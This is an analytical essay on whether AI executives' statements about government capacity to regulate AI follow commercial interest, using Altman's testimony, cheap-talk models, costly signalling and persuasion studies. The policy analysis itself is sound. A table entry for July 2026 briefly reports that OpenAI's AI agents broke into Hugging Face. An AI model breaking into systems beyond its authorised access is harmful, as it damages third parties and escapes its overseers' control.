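# Do AI executives' claims about government competence follow their companies' interests?

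## What the executives claim and what their companies stand to gain

A few companies train frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their leaders often talk about whether a government agency could judge a model's safety, whether officials understand the technology, and whether the state should own it. Their companies would have to follow any rules the government makes, and a rule that costs one company money may cost its rival more. Critics therefore suspect that executives call governments competent or incompetent depending on which helps their firms.

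Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the most familiar example. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, his first recommendation was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale" and can take the license away (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*).

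Altman's position changed between 2023 and 2025, but less than the two quotations suggest. In 2023 he wanted licenses only for models more powerful than those then on sale, and wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects. In 2025 he was answering a loaded question, and when Senator Brian Schatz asked later in the same hearing whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. But his 2023 proposals also included tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed", which amount to prior approval.

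Altman attributed the change to learning, saying that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" that policy could go too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing the business and fitting in with the "vibes", which had shifted since 2023. His guess combines two more explanations, commercial interest and a new political audience. A fourth is that Altman had a settled conviction that hardly moved, and only the senators' questions changed. The two quotations are consistent with all four explanations, so they can't show which is right.

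### Ability, policy and trust

The question is hard partly because people confuse claims about what government can do, proposals for what it should do, and judgments on whether to trust it with power. Altman said "disastrous" in answer to a question from Cruz about the race with China, and his reasons concerned training data, chip factories and products that foreigners would choose over Chinese ones. He said nothing about whether an agency would be any good at approving models, though "disastrous" is easy to mistake for a judgment of officials' competence.

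An executive's view of government competence does not determine their position on regulation. An executive can think officials are able to vet models and still oppose vetting because delays would let competitors take the market. Another can think officials are slow and ill-informed and still want licensing because companies would otherwise evaluate their own models. Someone who distrusts the people in power may fear a capable agency more than an incompetent one.

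It is unsurprising when an executive's proposals change as costs change, but a belief about the skill of officials should change in response to news about officials. If it changes without such news, and in the direction that suits the company, suspicion of self-interest is reasonable.

### The four parts of state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to do a task well. For AI, it consists of expertise, speed, legal authority and restraint, and a government may have plenty of one and little of another.

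Expertise means having people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the 2025 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, "is where standards go to be adopted", though not necessarily where people first create them. On this view, industry has the expertise and the government ratifies what industry develops. Altman went further. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier he had sounded more optimistic. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run a licensing agency, Altman offered to send names. An agency that hired from a list drawn up by its largest licensee would be prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the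 industry it was meant to restrain.

Speed here means a government's ability to act before the technology changes. In September 2026, Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*) that Congress had seemed ready to act in 2023. He attributed its failure to act to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress "to do big things".

Legal authority is the power to compel. In the same interview, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release and pointed out that the review was voluntary: "But we of course did it." He was right about the law. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, President Trump's June 2026 order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for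 AI models. A government can therefore lack capacity by choice.

Restraint is the tendency not to abuse or overextend power once it is granted. Altman's 2025 fear that policy could "go too far" is a mild doubt about restraint, since it concerns overreach and not bad faith. Listeners can partly check claims about the other three parts against staff lists, review times and statutes. But a claim about restraint is a forecast of how future officials will behave, so an executive can change it with little risk of embarrassment.

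### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

A transparency rule requires companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but no official has to approve anything. California and New York both have one.

Mandatory testing requires companies to have their models evaluated but need not give anyone the power to block a release. Federal testing is so far voluntary. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a rejected May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The White House finished a framework for these tests in August but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not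 publish it.

Licensing means that a company needs government permission, which officials can withdraw, to build or release certain models. Pre-release approval is a type of licensing in which officials must clear each model before it reaches users. The word "licensing" can mislead in the current debate, because the main bill in Congress would license the auditors who inspect AI companies, not the models.

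Nationalization, at the far end, is state ownership or control of a company. Public equity stakes and compulsory orders are its weaker relatives.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, does not belong on this scale because it determines who makes the rules, not how strict they are. The version members of Congress circulated in June 2026 would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave them free to regulate how people use those models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

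### Who would gain and who would lose

A company's regulatory interest is what it gains or loses from a rule through cost, delay, liability, sales and harm to rivals. The table describes this interest for five commercial positions. An open-weight developer lets anyone download its models. The entries are predictions that readers can compare with what executives later say.

| Instrument | Market leader | Follower | Open-weight developer | Government contractor | Company about to list its shares |
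|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | Little change | Unclear: calms investors, exposes incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Unclear: delay, but a mark of safety | Loss: delay while catching up | Loss: cannot recall a released model | Gain: closer ties to officials | Unclear: delay, but fewer surprises |
| Licensing | Unclear: delay, but fewer rivals | Loss, unless licensed early | Large loss: cannot police copies | Unclear: good access, more dependence | Unclear: settled rules, but a license can vanish |
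| Nationalization | Large loss | Loss, or a rescue | Large loss | Loss of independence | Large loss: little left to sell |
| Preemption | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little change | Gain: fewer legal risks |

The licensing row has the most "unclear" entries, and licensing is the instrument people argue about most. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring the leader an extra $400 million a month and that approval takes three months. The license would then cost the leader at least $1.2 billion before fees. The leader would come out ahead only if the rivals that the license shuts out or slows down would have taken more than that. That depends on whether those rivals need the license, and an American agency has little hold over a Chinese developer that posts its models for anyone to download. In 2025 Altman told senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time".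 By then, a license that might have protected OpenAI in 2023 looked more likely to hold it back.

Altman's change of tone does not support the commercial explanation, because that explanation would also have fit if his tone had stayed the same. Had he kept praising licenses in 2025, the same critics could have cited the same table to argue that OpenAI wanted to lock out smaller American firms. The explanation can be tested only in cases where a company's interest is clear beforehand, such as how many days the government may hold a model before release. No developer gains from a longer wait, and some in the industry asked for fewer days.

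A leading AI company that supports a bill with size thresholds is asking for compliance costs that most of its smaller competitors would escape, at least until they grow. Axios mentions the criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic back rules that would make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up, which is a fair concern about rules that apply equally to everyone. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Lighter duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending.

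An executive's warning that the company's own product is dangerous can serve the company's interests, even though it seems to go against them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave such warnings and asked for regulation and independent testing before release. The Associated Press report on the warnings, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), pointed to the midterm elections and to the stock listings both companies were preparing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of extinction is more comfortable for the industry than talk of surveillance, hacking or AI in war. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, a claim anyone can check against the record.

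A company may also belong in several columns. In 2026, OpenAI was a market leader preparing to list its shares, and those two positions can create conflicting interests.

### People, agencies and bills

Most of the executives discussed in this section were on the guest list for a White House meeting in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). They were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Sundar Pichai of Google; Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceX; and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the others buy. The section also discusses Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

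The agencies and laws that come up most often are these:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the small federal office that tests AI models, with the companies' consent. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025, as Nextgov/FCW recount in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).
- The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and NIST. Its secretary is Howard Lutnick.
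- SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest models. Cruz told the 2025 hearing that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 53 is the California transparency law that Newsom signed a year later.
- The RAISE Act is New York's law for frontier developers, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Illinois followed in 2026, and Roll Call (2026) lists all three states' laws among those that the June preemption draft would "federalize".
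- The FRONTIER Act is a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require published safety plans and outside audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it in committee.

### US policy from 2023 to December 2026

The White House has lately preferred agreements to rules. On September 29, 2026, it unveiled an executive order and an accord with the AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces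 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord is not binding, but on December 3 it got its first deadlines, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

| Date | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman asks senators for a licensing agency; the Biden administration creates the AI Safety Institute | Tech Policy Press, ABC News |
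| 2024 to 2025 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047; Trump returns to office; a December 2025 order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | eWeek |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to models; two House members publish the preemption draft | BGR, eWeek |
| July to August 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act; the White House completes its unpublished testing framework | LegiScan, CBS News |
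| September to December 2026 | The accord, the new task force and the first deadlines | Robles, Carter, Political Wire |

Between the hearings of 2023 and 2025, both OpenAI's commercial position and the party in the White House changed, so it is hard to tell which change moved Altman. September 2026 offers more useful evidence, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were then asking for regulation while Trump was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". They were not telling the president what he wanted to hear, but they may have had Democrats in mind. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) notes that the party is set to hold both chambers of Congress from January.

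## How much an interested speaker's word is worth in theory and in experiments

When a senator asks Altman whether an agency could vet AI models, Altman knows more about the subject than the senator does, and any resulting policy would affect his company. If the answer itself carries no penalty for Altman and the senator can't check it at the time, economists call it cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk from an interested speaker can inform a wary listener, though it conveys less as their interests diverge.

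### The cheap-talk model

In the model, a sender knows a fact, and a receiver who doesn't know it has to make a decision that affects them both. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses an adviser and a president as the example. Here the sender is an AI company, the receiver is Congress, and the decision is how light the rules on AI should be, on a scale from 0 (the strictest licensing) to 1 (no rules at all). The best level for the public is t, which is low if officials could vet models well and high if they would mostly cause delay. The company knows t, while Congress knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

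The company sends a message, and Congress then sets the rules at some level y. Congress wants y to equal t, the best level, and its loss is (y − t)². The company's loss is (y − t − b)², where b is its bias, because it always wants the rules lighter than the best level by b. Both sides agree that less capable officials call for lighter rules and disagree only about how light the rules should be. Congress knows the size of b.

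In this setting, Congress can't rely on the company to report the exact best level. Suppose b is 0.1, the best level is 0.5, and Congress believes any number the company gives. The company will report 0.6 and get the rules it wants. If Congress expects this and subtracts 0.1, the company will report 0.7, and so on until Congress can learn nothing from the numbers.

At the other extreme, the company may complain about regulators regardless of what it knows. Congress then ignores the complaint and sets the rules at 0.5, the average, so the company has no reason to say anything else. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible.

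Between the two extremes, the company can be honest but vague. Say it sends one message ("strict rules would work") when t is below some cutoff c, and another ("light rules are best") when t is above it. Congress responds to each message by choosing the middle of the range, which is c/2 for the strict message and (c + 1)/2 for the light one. The company will report truthfully only if, when t is exactly c, it doesn't care which message it sends. Its favorite level at that point is c + b, so c + b has to lie halfway between the two levels Congress might choose:

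c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2] = c/2 + ¼

c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and Congress sets the rules at 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows t is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. If t is slightly lower, the company prefers 0.15, so it has no reason to lie.

The cutoff is at 0.3 rather than in the middle because the company leans toward light rules and Congress has to allow for that. Before hearing anything, Congress would have chosen 0.5. "Light rules are best" moves its choice only to 0.65, while "strict rules would work" moves it to 0.15. The message that goes against the company's known lean is therefore more informative, even though the company could send either one just as easily.

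A company with a smaller bias can be more precise. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule. Each range has to be wider than the one before it by 4b, so with p messages the narrowest range has a width of 1/p − 2b(p − 1), and this has to be more than zero. With b = 0.1, three messages would need a range of negative width, so two is the most the company can manage. (Dean's sender leans the other way, which puts the cutoff at 0.7. The same thing would happen here if the scale ran from light to strict.)

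| Company's bias, b | Most messages it can credibly send | Cutoffs | Congress's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

In the last row the single message conveys nothing, and Congress errs as much as if the company had stayed silent. The company is worse off too. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that, with these losses, both sides prefer the outcome in which more information gets through. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such outcomes exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

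### Where AI executives differ from the model's sender

In the model, Congress knows the company's bias, but for AI rules even the direction of the bias is often unclear. Licensing, for example, could help or hurt a market leader. A listener who doesn't know the direction of a speaker's bias can't tell which of the two messages goes against it.

The company in the model also knows t exactly. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's expertise, or how closely its reports track the truth, from its bias, or how far its reports tend to sit above or below the truth. The head of an AI laboratory has expertise on how hard it is to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, but a former civil servant may well know more about whether a federal office could hire good testers or whether Congress would fund them.

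A speaker who wants the same outcome regardless of the facts is even less credible. An executive who would always like the lightest possible rules can't credibly say how light they should be, just as a job applicant can't credibly claim to be a good worker. But such a speaker may still be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both goods. But if the seller says which is better, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an executive's general complaint about government may deserve little weight, while a remark that NIST is better placed than a new agency may deserve more.

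This works only if the company gains equally from either answer. An executive who would find one agency slightly easier to deal with will name that agency. Wolitzky similarly questions whether these results hold when what the speaker wants changes slightly.

Comparing speakers also helps. If two companies both know the facts and lean in different directions, the receiver can learn the whole truth by threatening to do something both would hate if their accounts disagree. Congress can't make that threat, and Wolitzky concedes that the assumption behind it is not necessarily realistic. A weaker but more practical conclusion is that agreement between companies with opposed interests is better evidence than agreement between companies that want the same thing.

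All of this applies to claims that listeners can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can verify claims, and so can withhold information but not lie. A statement that a review took 40 days fits those models, because someone can look it up. An executive can still choose which checkable facts to mention, so a listener should ask which reviews the executive left out.

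### Costly signals, rivals and allies

Economists' usual remedy for cheap talk is to look at what a signal costs the speaker. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see who is able, and asking applicants is useless because they would all say they are. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $200,000, and getting one costs able students $150,000 in money and effort but weaker students $250,000, because they find the work harder. Only able students will enroll, so the degree is good evidence of ability even if they learn nothing at college. A costly signal works because it would be too expensive for someone without the quality it signals.

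An AI company's praise for binding tests is strong evidence of sincerity only if backing them costs more than an insincere company would pay for the good publicity. If looking responsible is worth $100 million to a company, a concession that costs it $20 million is weak evidence, while one that costs $500 million is strong evidence. Endorsing a strict bill that has no chance of passing costs almost nothing, however much the company would lose if the bill became law. Lobbying expenses show how badly a company wants a rule, but the company may want it for reasons it doesn't give.

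A costly signal shows only that the speaker believes the claim. An executive who turns down government money because they think officials are incompetent may still be wrong.

Supporting regulation may not be costly for a company, even if the rules raise its own expenses. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from such rules if they raise its rivals' costs more. For example, if a leading company can serve a customer for $6 and its only rival for $9, the leader can charge just under $9 and keep about $3. If a new rule adds $1 to the leader's cost and $3 to the rival's, the leader can charge just under $12 and keep about $5. An audit that costs every company the same amount has roughly this effect, because a large company spreads the cost over more customers. The gain disappears if customers can switch to a company that the rule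 does not cover.

A market leader who calls regulators competent may therefore be helping itself as much as a follower who calls them incompetent. This makes it harder to identify statements against interest, which are claims that would hurt the speaker if people believed them.

George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture concluded in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026). Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* applies this to technology. The gains from a badly designed rule go to a few large companies, which have every reason to organize, while the costs are spread thinly across a public that doesn't organize. Agencies also lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies alone, so they turn to the industry for guidance.

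On this account, a weak agency is a danger even to people who want strict rules, because the companies will end up writing them. The remedy might be to regulate less or to fund the agency properly, and an executive who complains about officials' ignorance will usually mention only the remedy that suits the company. Dickinson is an advocate for relying on existing general law rather than new statutes for each technology. Stigler's generalization is also too strong if taken literally, since industries fight many rules and lose. Capture is a claim about whom a rule ends up serving, which nobody can determine from an executive's speech. Dario Amodei has complained that critics misapply the term.

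In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same policy. Some American states banned liquor sales on Sundays with the backing of Baptists, who supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who benefited because legal sellers had to close. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons while pleasing both groups.

In AI policy, safety advocates resemble the Baptists, and established companies are the suspected bootleggers. But a single company can be both, since its founders may fear the technology and its finance department may like the effect of regulation on competitors. The two motives differ on enforcement, because only the Baptists would want the police to catch bootleggers. So a company that supports regulation only to burden its rivals should lose interest in the clauses that would constrain the company itself.

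### The arithmetic of an interested claim

Bayes' rule gives how much a statement should change a listener's mind. The listener multiplies their prior odds on a claim by how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if the claim were true, divided by how likely the speaker would be to make it if the claim were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that regulators are competent to vet AI models. A company that wants light rules says they aren't. It would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. The odds that regulators aren't competent rise from 1 to 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the probability the listener gives this rises only from 50% to 53%.

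Now suppose the same words come from a company with the opposite interest, perhaps one that wants people to trust regulators because it hopes a license will keep smaller rivals out. It would say regulators aren't up to the job with probability 0.3 if that were true and 0.03 if it were false. The ratio is 10, which raises the listener's belief to 91%.

These probabilities are invented, and in practice a listener has to guess them. In this example, the listener learns more from the company that wants light rules when it does not complain. It stays quiet with probability 0.1 if regulators are incapable and 0.2 if they are capable, so its silence lowers the listener's belief that they are incapable from 50% to 33%. That is a much bigger change than its complaint produced, and it matches the cheap-talk model, where the message against the company's lean carried more information.

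A statement against a company's interest is persuasive because the company would very seldom make it if it were false. Rarity alone is not enough, because if a contrarian would make the same statement with probability 0.03 whether or not it were true, hearing it would tell the listener nothing about whether it is true.

Repetition by companies with the same interest adds little evidence. If five companies that want light rules reach the same view independently, each with the probabilities above, the listener's belief rises to 64%. If they are repeating one another or their trade association, it stays near 53%.

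The same arithmetic shows why a motive does not refute a claim. The listener in the example ended at 53%, slightly above the starting point. If the company would have complained anyway, the listener has reason to ignore the complaint and keep their earlier belief. Someone who was already 90% sure that regulators were incapable, say from reading an inspector's report, should be about 91% sure after the company speaks. It would be a mistake to conclude that regulators are capable because an interested company says they aren't.

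There is an exception when a company is more likely to criticize a strong regulator, which threatens it, than a weak one. If it would complain with probability 0.6 about a weak regulator and 0.8 about a strong one, its complaint should lower a listener's belief that the regulator is weak from 50% to 43%. Before applying this exception, a listener needs evidence that the company behaves this way, such as a history of silence about ineffective agencies.

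An executive's motive also matters less when the executive gives an argument. If Altman said that an agency was too slow and cited its review times, people could judge the claim by those times instead of relying on his word. His remark that the Astra review was voluntary was accurate, even though it made OpenAI look cooperative. Critics have motives too. Some of them compete with the companies, campaign against them or raise money by warning about them, and their claims about regulators should be weighed in the same way.

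### What people do when they know the speaker's interest

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the cheap-talk model with a game played for money. One player learned a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a partner, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The partner earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by an amount d, set at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In theory, senders should tell the truth when d is 0.5 and send messages that carry no information when d is 4.

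The theory's central prediction held. As the sender's and partner's interests diverged, the messages became less informative and partners relied on them less. Average earnings were also close to the theoretical figures. But the messages conveyed more information than the theory predicts. When d was 4 and the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and 7 or 9 in only 11%. The true number averaged 3.25, whereas it would have averaged 5 if the messages had carried no information.

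Senders in that game mostly exaggerated, but their messages were still informative. A partner who believed the message "5" would have chosen 5, as would one who ignored it and played the average. Both would have done better to choose 3. In this setting, the best response to a biased speaker was to adjust the claim downward rather than ignore it.

The pattern holds across experiments. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji found in 1995 that less information gets through as preferences diverge, in a similar game with four numbers. Cai and Wang saw no sign that players learned to communicate less over 31 rounds, and changes to the payoffs and the permitted messages made little difference. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (2022), Lafky, Lai and Lim write that information sharing in such experiments "persistently exceeds what theory predicts". Most of the truthful messages in their strategic game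 were the best replies to what players believed about their opponents, so a taste for honesty does not seem to be the main reason players share more than predicted.

A chief executive testifying before a Senate committee has a reputation to protect, which might make the executive more honest than the anonymous players in laboratory experiments. The executive also has a communications staff, which the players lacked. Listeners in the experiments tended to trust biased speakers too much, and the direction of that error probably carries over to executives' testimony.

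Psychologists have instead studied whom people find convincing. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, readers found an argument for tougher courts about as persuasive from a criminal as from a prosecutor. The criminal had little success when he argued for more lenient courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, cites the study to show that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

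Eagly, Wood and Chaiken ran a more detailed test, which Wood (1978) describes in the master's thesis *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. The experimenters also varied the audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

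The lawyer was less persuasive when he said what his background or audience would lead people to expect, but the reasons differed. With an environmental past, he seemed sincere but blinkered, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he praised the environment to environmentalists, he seemed insincere, which Wood calls a reporting bias, because he might have been telling them what they wanted to hear.

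The distinction between knowledge bias and reporting bias is useful for judging AI executives. An executive who has spent a career in technology companies and met officials mainly when they caused delays may sincerely underrate government. One who criticizes licensing in front of a senator who has just called it heavy-handed may be doing so out of politeness. A costly signal separates speakers who mean what they say from those who don't, so it helps with reporting bias but not with knowledge bias.

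Wood lists nine studies from 1942 to 1976 in which speakers who departed from expectations generally came across as more honest and expert, and were more persuasive. Two others fit less well. In one, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. Wood suspects that some experimenters failed to create the expectations they were trying to test, and notes that few measured those expectations.

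These studies measured persuasion, so they don't show that the listeners were right to be persuaded. Anyone who understands the effect can also exploit it. An executive who warns that the company's own product is dangerous will seem to be arguing against their own interest, like the criminal who argues for tougher courts, whether or not the warning hurts the company.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that telling an audience about a conflict of interest can make things worse. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) recounts that their volunteers earned money for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins, with advice from other participants. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Volunteers who were told this didn't discount the advice enough. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed also exaggerated more, because they felt morally licensed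 to do so and expected listeners to discount what they said.

Field evidence on disclosure is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that require drug companies to reveal payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. A 2012 federal law barely changed average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

AI executives' financial interest in AI is well known, so they resemble the advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed. If the coin-jar result applies to them, senators who keep that interest in mind will still discount the executives' claims too little. The result may apply only weakly, because an adviser in a laboratory speaks once and is not contradicted, while rivals, journalists and former employees can dispute what an executive says. Still, the experiments suggest that listeners who think they are skeptical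 enough should probably be a little more skeptical.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

An executive's view on whether government can regulate AI might change or stay the same for years. Company interest, learning, political audience and settled conviction could each explain this. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a view changes, which way it moves, who hears it and what the speaker will give up for it.

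| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Changes when the company's commercial position changes or the terms of a rule become known | Toward whatever helps the company | Loudest to those who decide the rule | The speaker drops the view once it becomes expensive |
| Learning | Changes after news about officials or the technology | Either way, sometimes against the company | The same to everyone | The speaker accepts some cost |
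| Political audience | Changes after elections, or from one room to the next | Toward the listeners' own views | Different for different listeners | The speaker avoids friction, sometimes at the company's expense |
| Settled conviction | Little or no change, though the questions may change | None | The same to everyone | The speaker keeps the view when it becomes expensive |

Wood draws on the psychologist Harold Kelley's principle that people give any one cause less credit when other plausible causes are present. That is a sound way to judge executives' changes of position. If an executive turns against licensing in the same year that rivals catch up, an agency bungles a review and a new president takes office, the change is weak evidence for any single explanation.

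An executive's statement is stronger evidence when interest and conviction would lead to different statements. Suppose a company now gains from a rule it used to oppose, but its chief executive still opposes the rule. Someone guided by interest might do that with probability 0.2, out of embarrassment or slowness, and someone with a settled conviction with probability 0.9. A listener who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now consider conviction 82% likely. Such cases are rare, and they are good evidence only if the company's interest is clear beforehand.

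Learning is the easiest explanation to offer for changing one's mind and among the hardest to test, because nobody else can see what an executive has learned. But people who have learned something can usually say what it was, such as that officials ran a test badly or that an office lost its staff. When Altman appealed to learning in 2025, he named no event, and his explanation would fit almost any change of view. People who are learning should also sometimes learn things that are bad for their companies. If an executive's lessons about government all favor lower costs for the company, it is fair to suspect that the company's interests influence which lessons the executive draws.

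Interest can shape executives' views without any dishonesty. Executives spend their days with people who share their incentives, and they hear more about a rule's drawbacks than its benefits. A view shaped this way reflects a knowledge bias, and an executive who holds it might defend it even at a real loss. Willingness to accept a loss is therefore good evidence that a statement isn't merely tactical, but weaker evidence that interest played no part.

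A founder's views can also shape the company's interests. Someone who distrusts central authority may choose to build a company that gives its models away, and someone who fears the technology may build one that sells itself on safety. Each company will then gain from policies its founder already believed in, so the founder's views will match the company's interests even though the views came first. Dated statements can help identify such cases, particularly any that founders made before they had a company to protect.

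## OpenAI's statements on licensing and testing, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders have made statements about AI rules since 2023, and each can be compared with the company's commercial position and the politics at the time. News reports use "license", "test", "evaluation" and "gate" interchangeably, which obscures the differences between proposals. The table therefore shows who could stop a release under each proposal, along with the claims about state capacity. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress at the time of every entry except the first, when Democrats held the Senate.

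| Date and president | What OpenAI asked for | Who could stop a release | State capacity asserted or denied | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Biden | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold; tests before release; outside audits | A government agency | Legal authority asserted; expertise to come partly from outside; speed in doubt | ChatGPT six months old; new Microsoft investment |
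| May 2025, Trump | "Sensible regulation"; no prior approval | The company | Need for NIST's expertise denied; restraint doubted | $500 billion data-center project; seeking to restructure and raise capital |
| April 2026, Trump | Public wealth funds, tax changes, shorter working weeks; some audits and incident reports | Unclear | Governments behind the technology, yet able to remake the economy | Two months from filing to list its shares |
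| June 2026, Trump | Mandatory federal evaluation; audits; preemption of state frontier-safety laws | The company | Federal expertise asserted; speed doubted; authority to block opposed | Files to list its shares |
| July 2026, Trump | Federal legislation and testing | The company | Federal expertise asserted; states' expertise denied | Its AI agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026, Trump | Mandatory national rules; parts of the FRONTIER Act; four California bills | The company, though governments would set bars for slowing or stopping | Legal authority asserted; speed doubted | Astra just released; lawsuits; share listing ahead |
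| November 2026, Trump, with Democrats about to take Congress | Limits, agreed among AI companies, on how far AI may exceed people | The companies, by agreement | Little asserted | Share listing ahead |

### The 2023 proposal

Altman told senators in May 2023 that he wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. His written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more cautious. It suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Registration only tells the government that a model exists, while a license lets officials refuse one, so Congress could have adopted the written proposal without giving anyone the power to refuse. Altman's later retreat therefore looks larger when compared with his spoken testimony than with his written statement.

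Altman did not assume in either version that officials were experts. He wanted "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of outside experts would help write and update the safety standards, and he wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. He was confident that Congress could create legal authority, but less confident that an agency could supply the expertise or speed by itself.

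The proposed tests would have burdened OpenAI little. Altman said the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, with help from outside specialists. These included the Alignment Research Center, which examined whether the model could carry out certain tasks on its own. A rule requiring outside tests would have made hastier rivals do what OpenAI was already doing, and Altman's threshold would have exempted the models then on sale. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts such a proposal, but a sincere company would also recommend its own practice to others, so the proposal is weak evidence of either motive.

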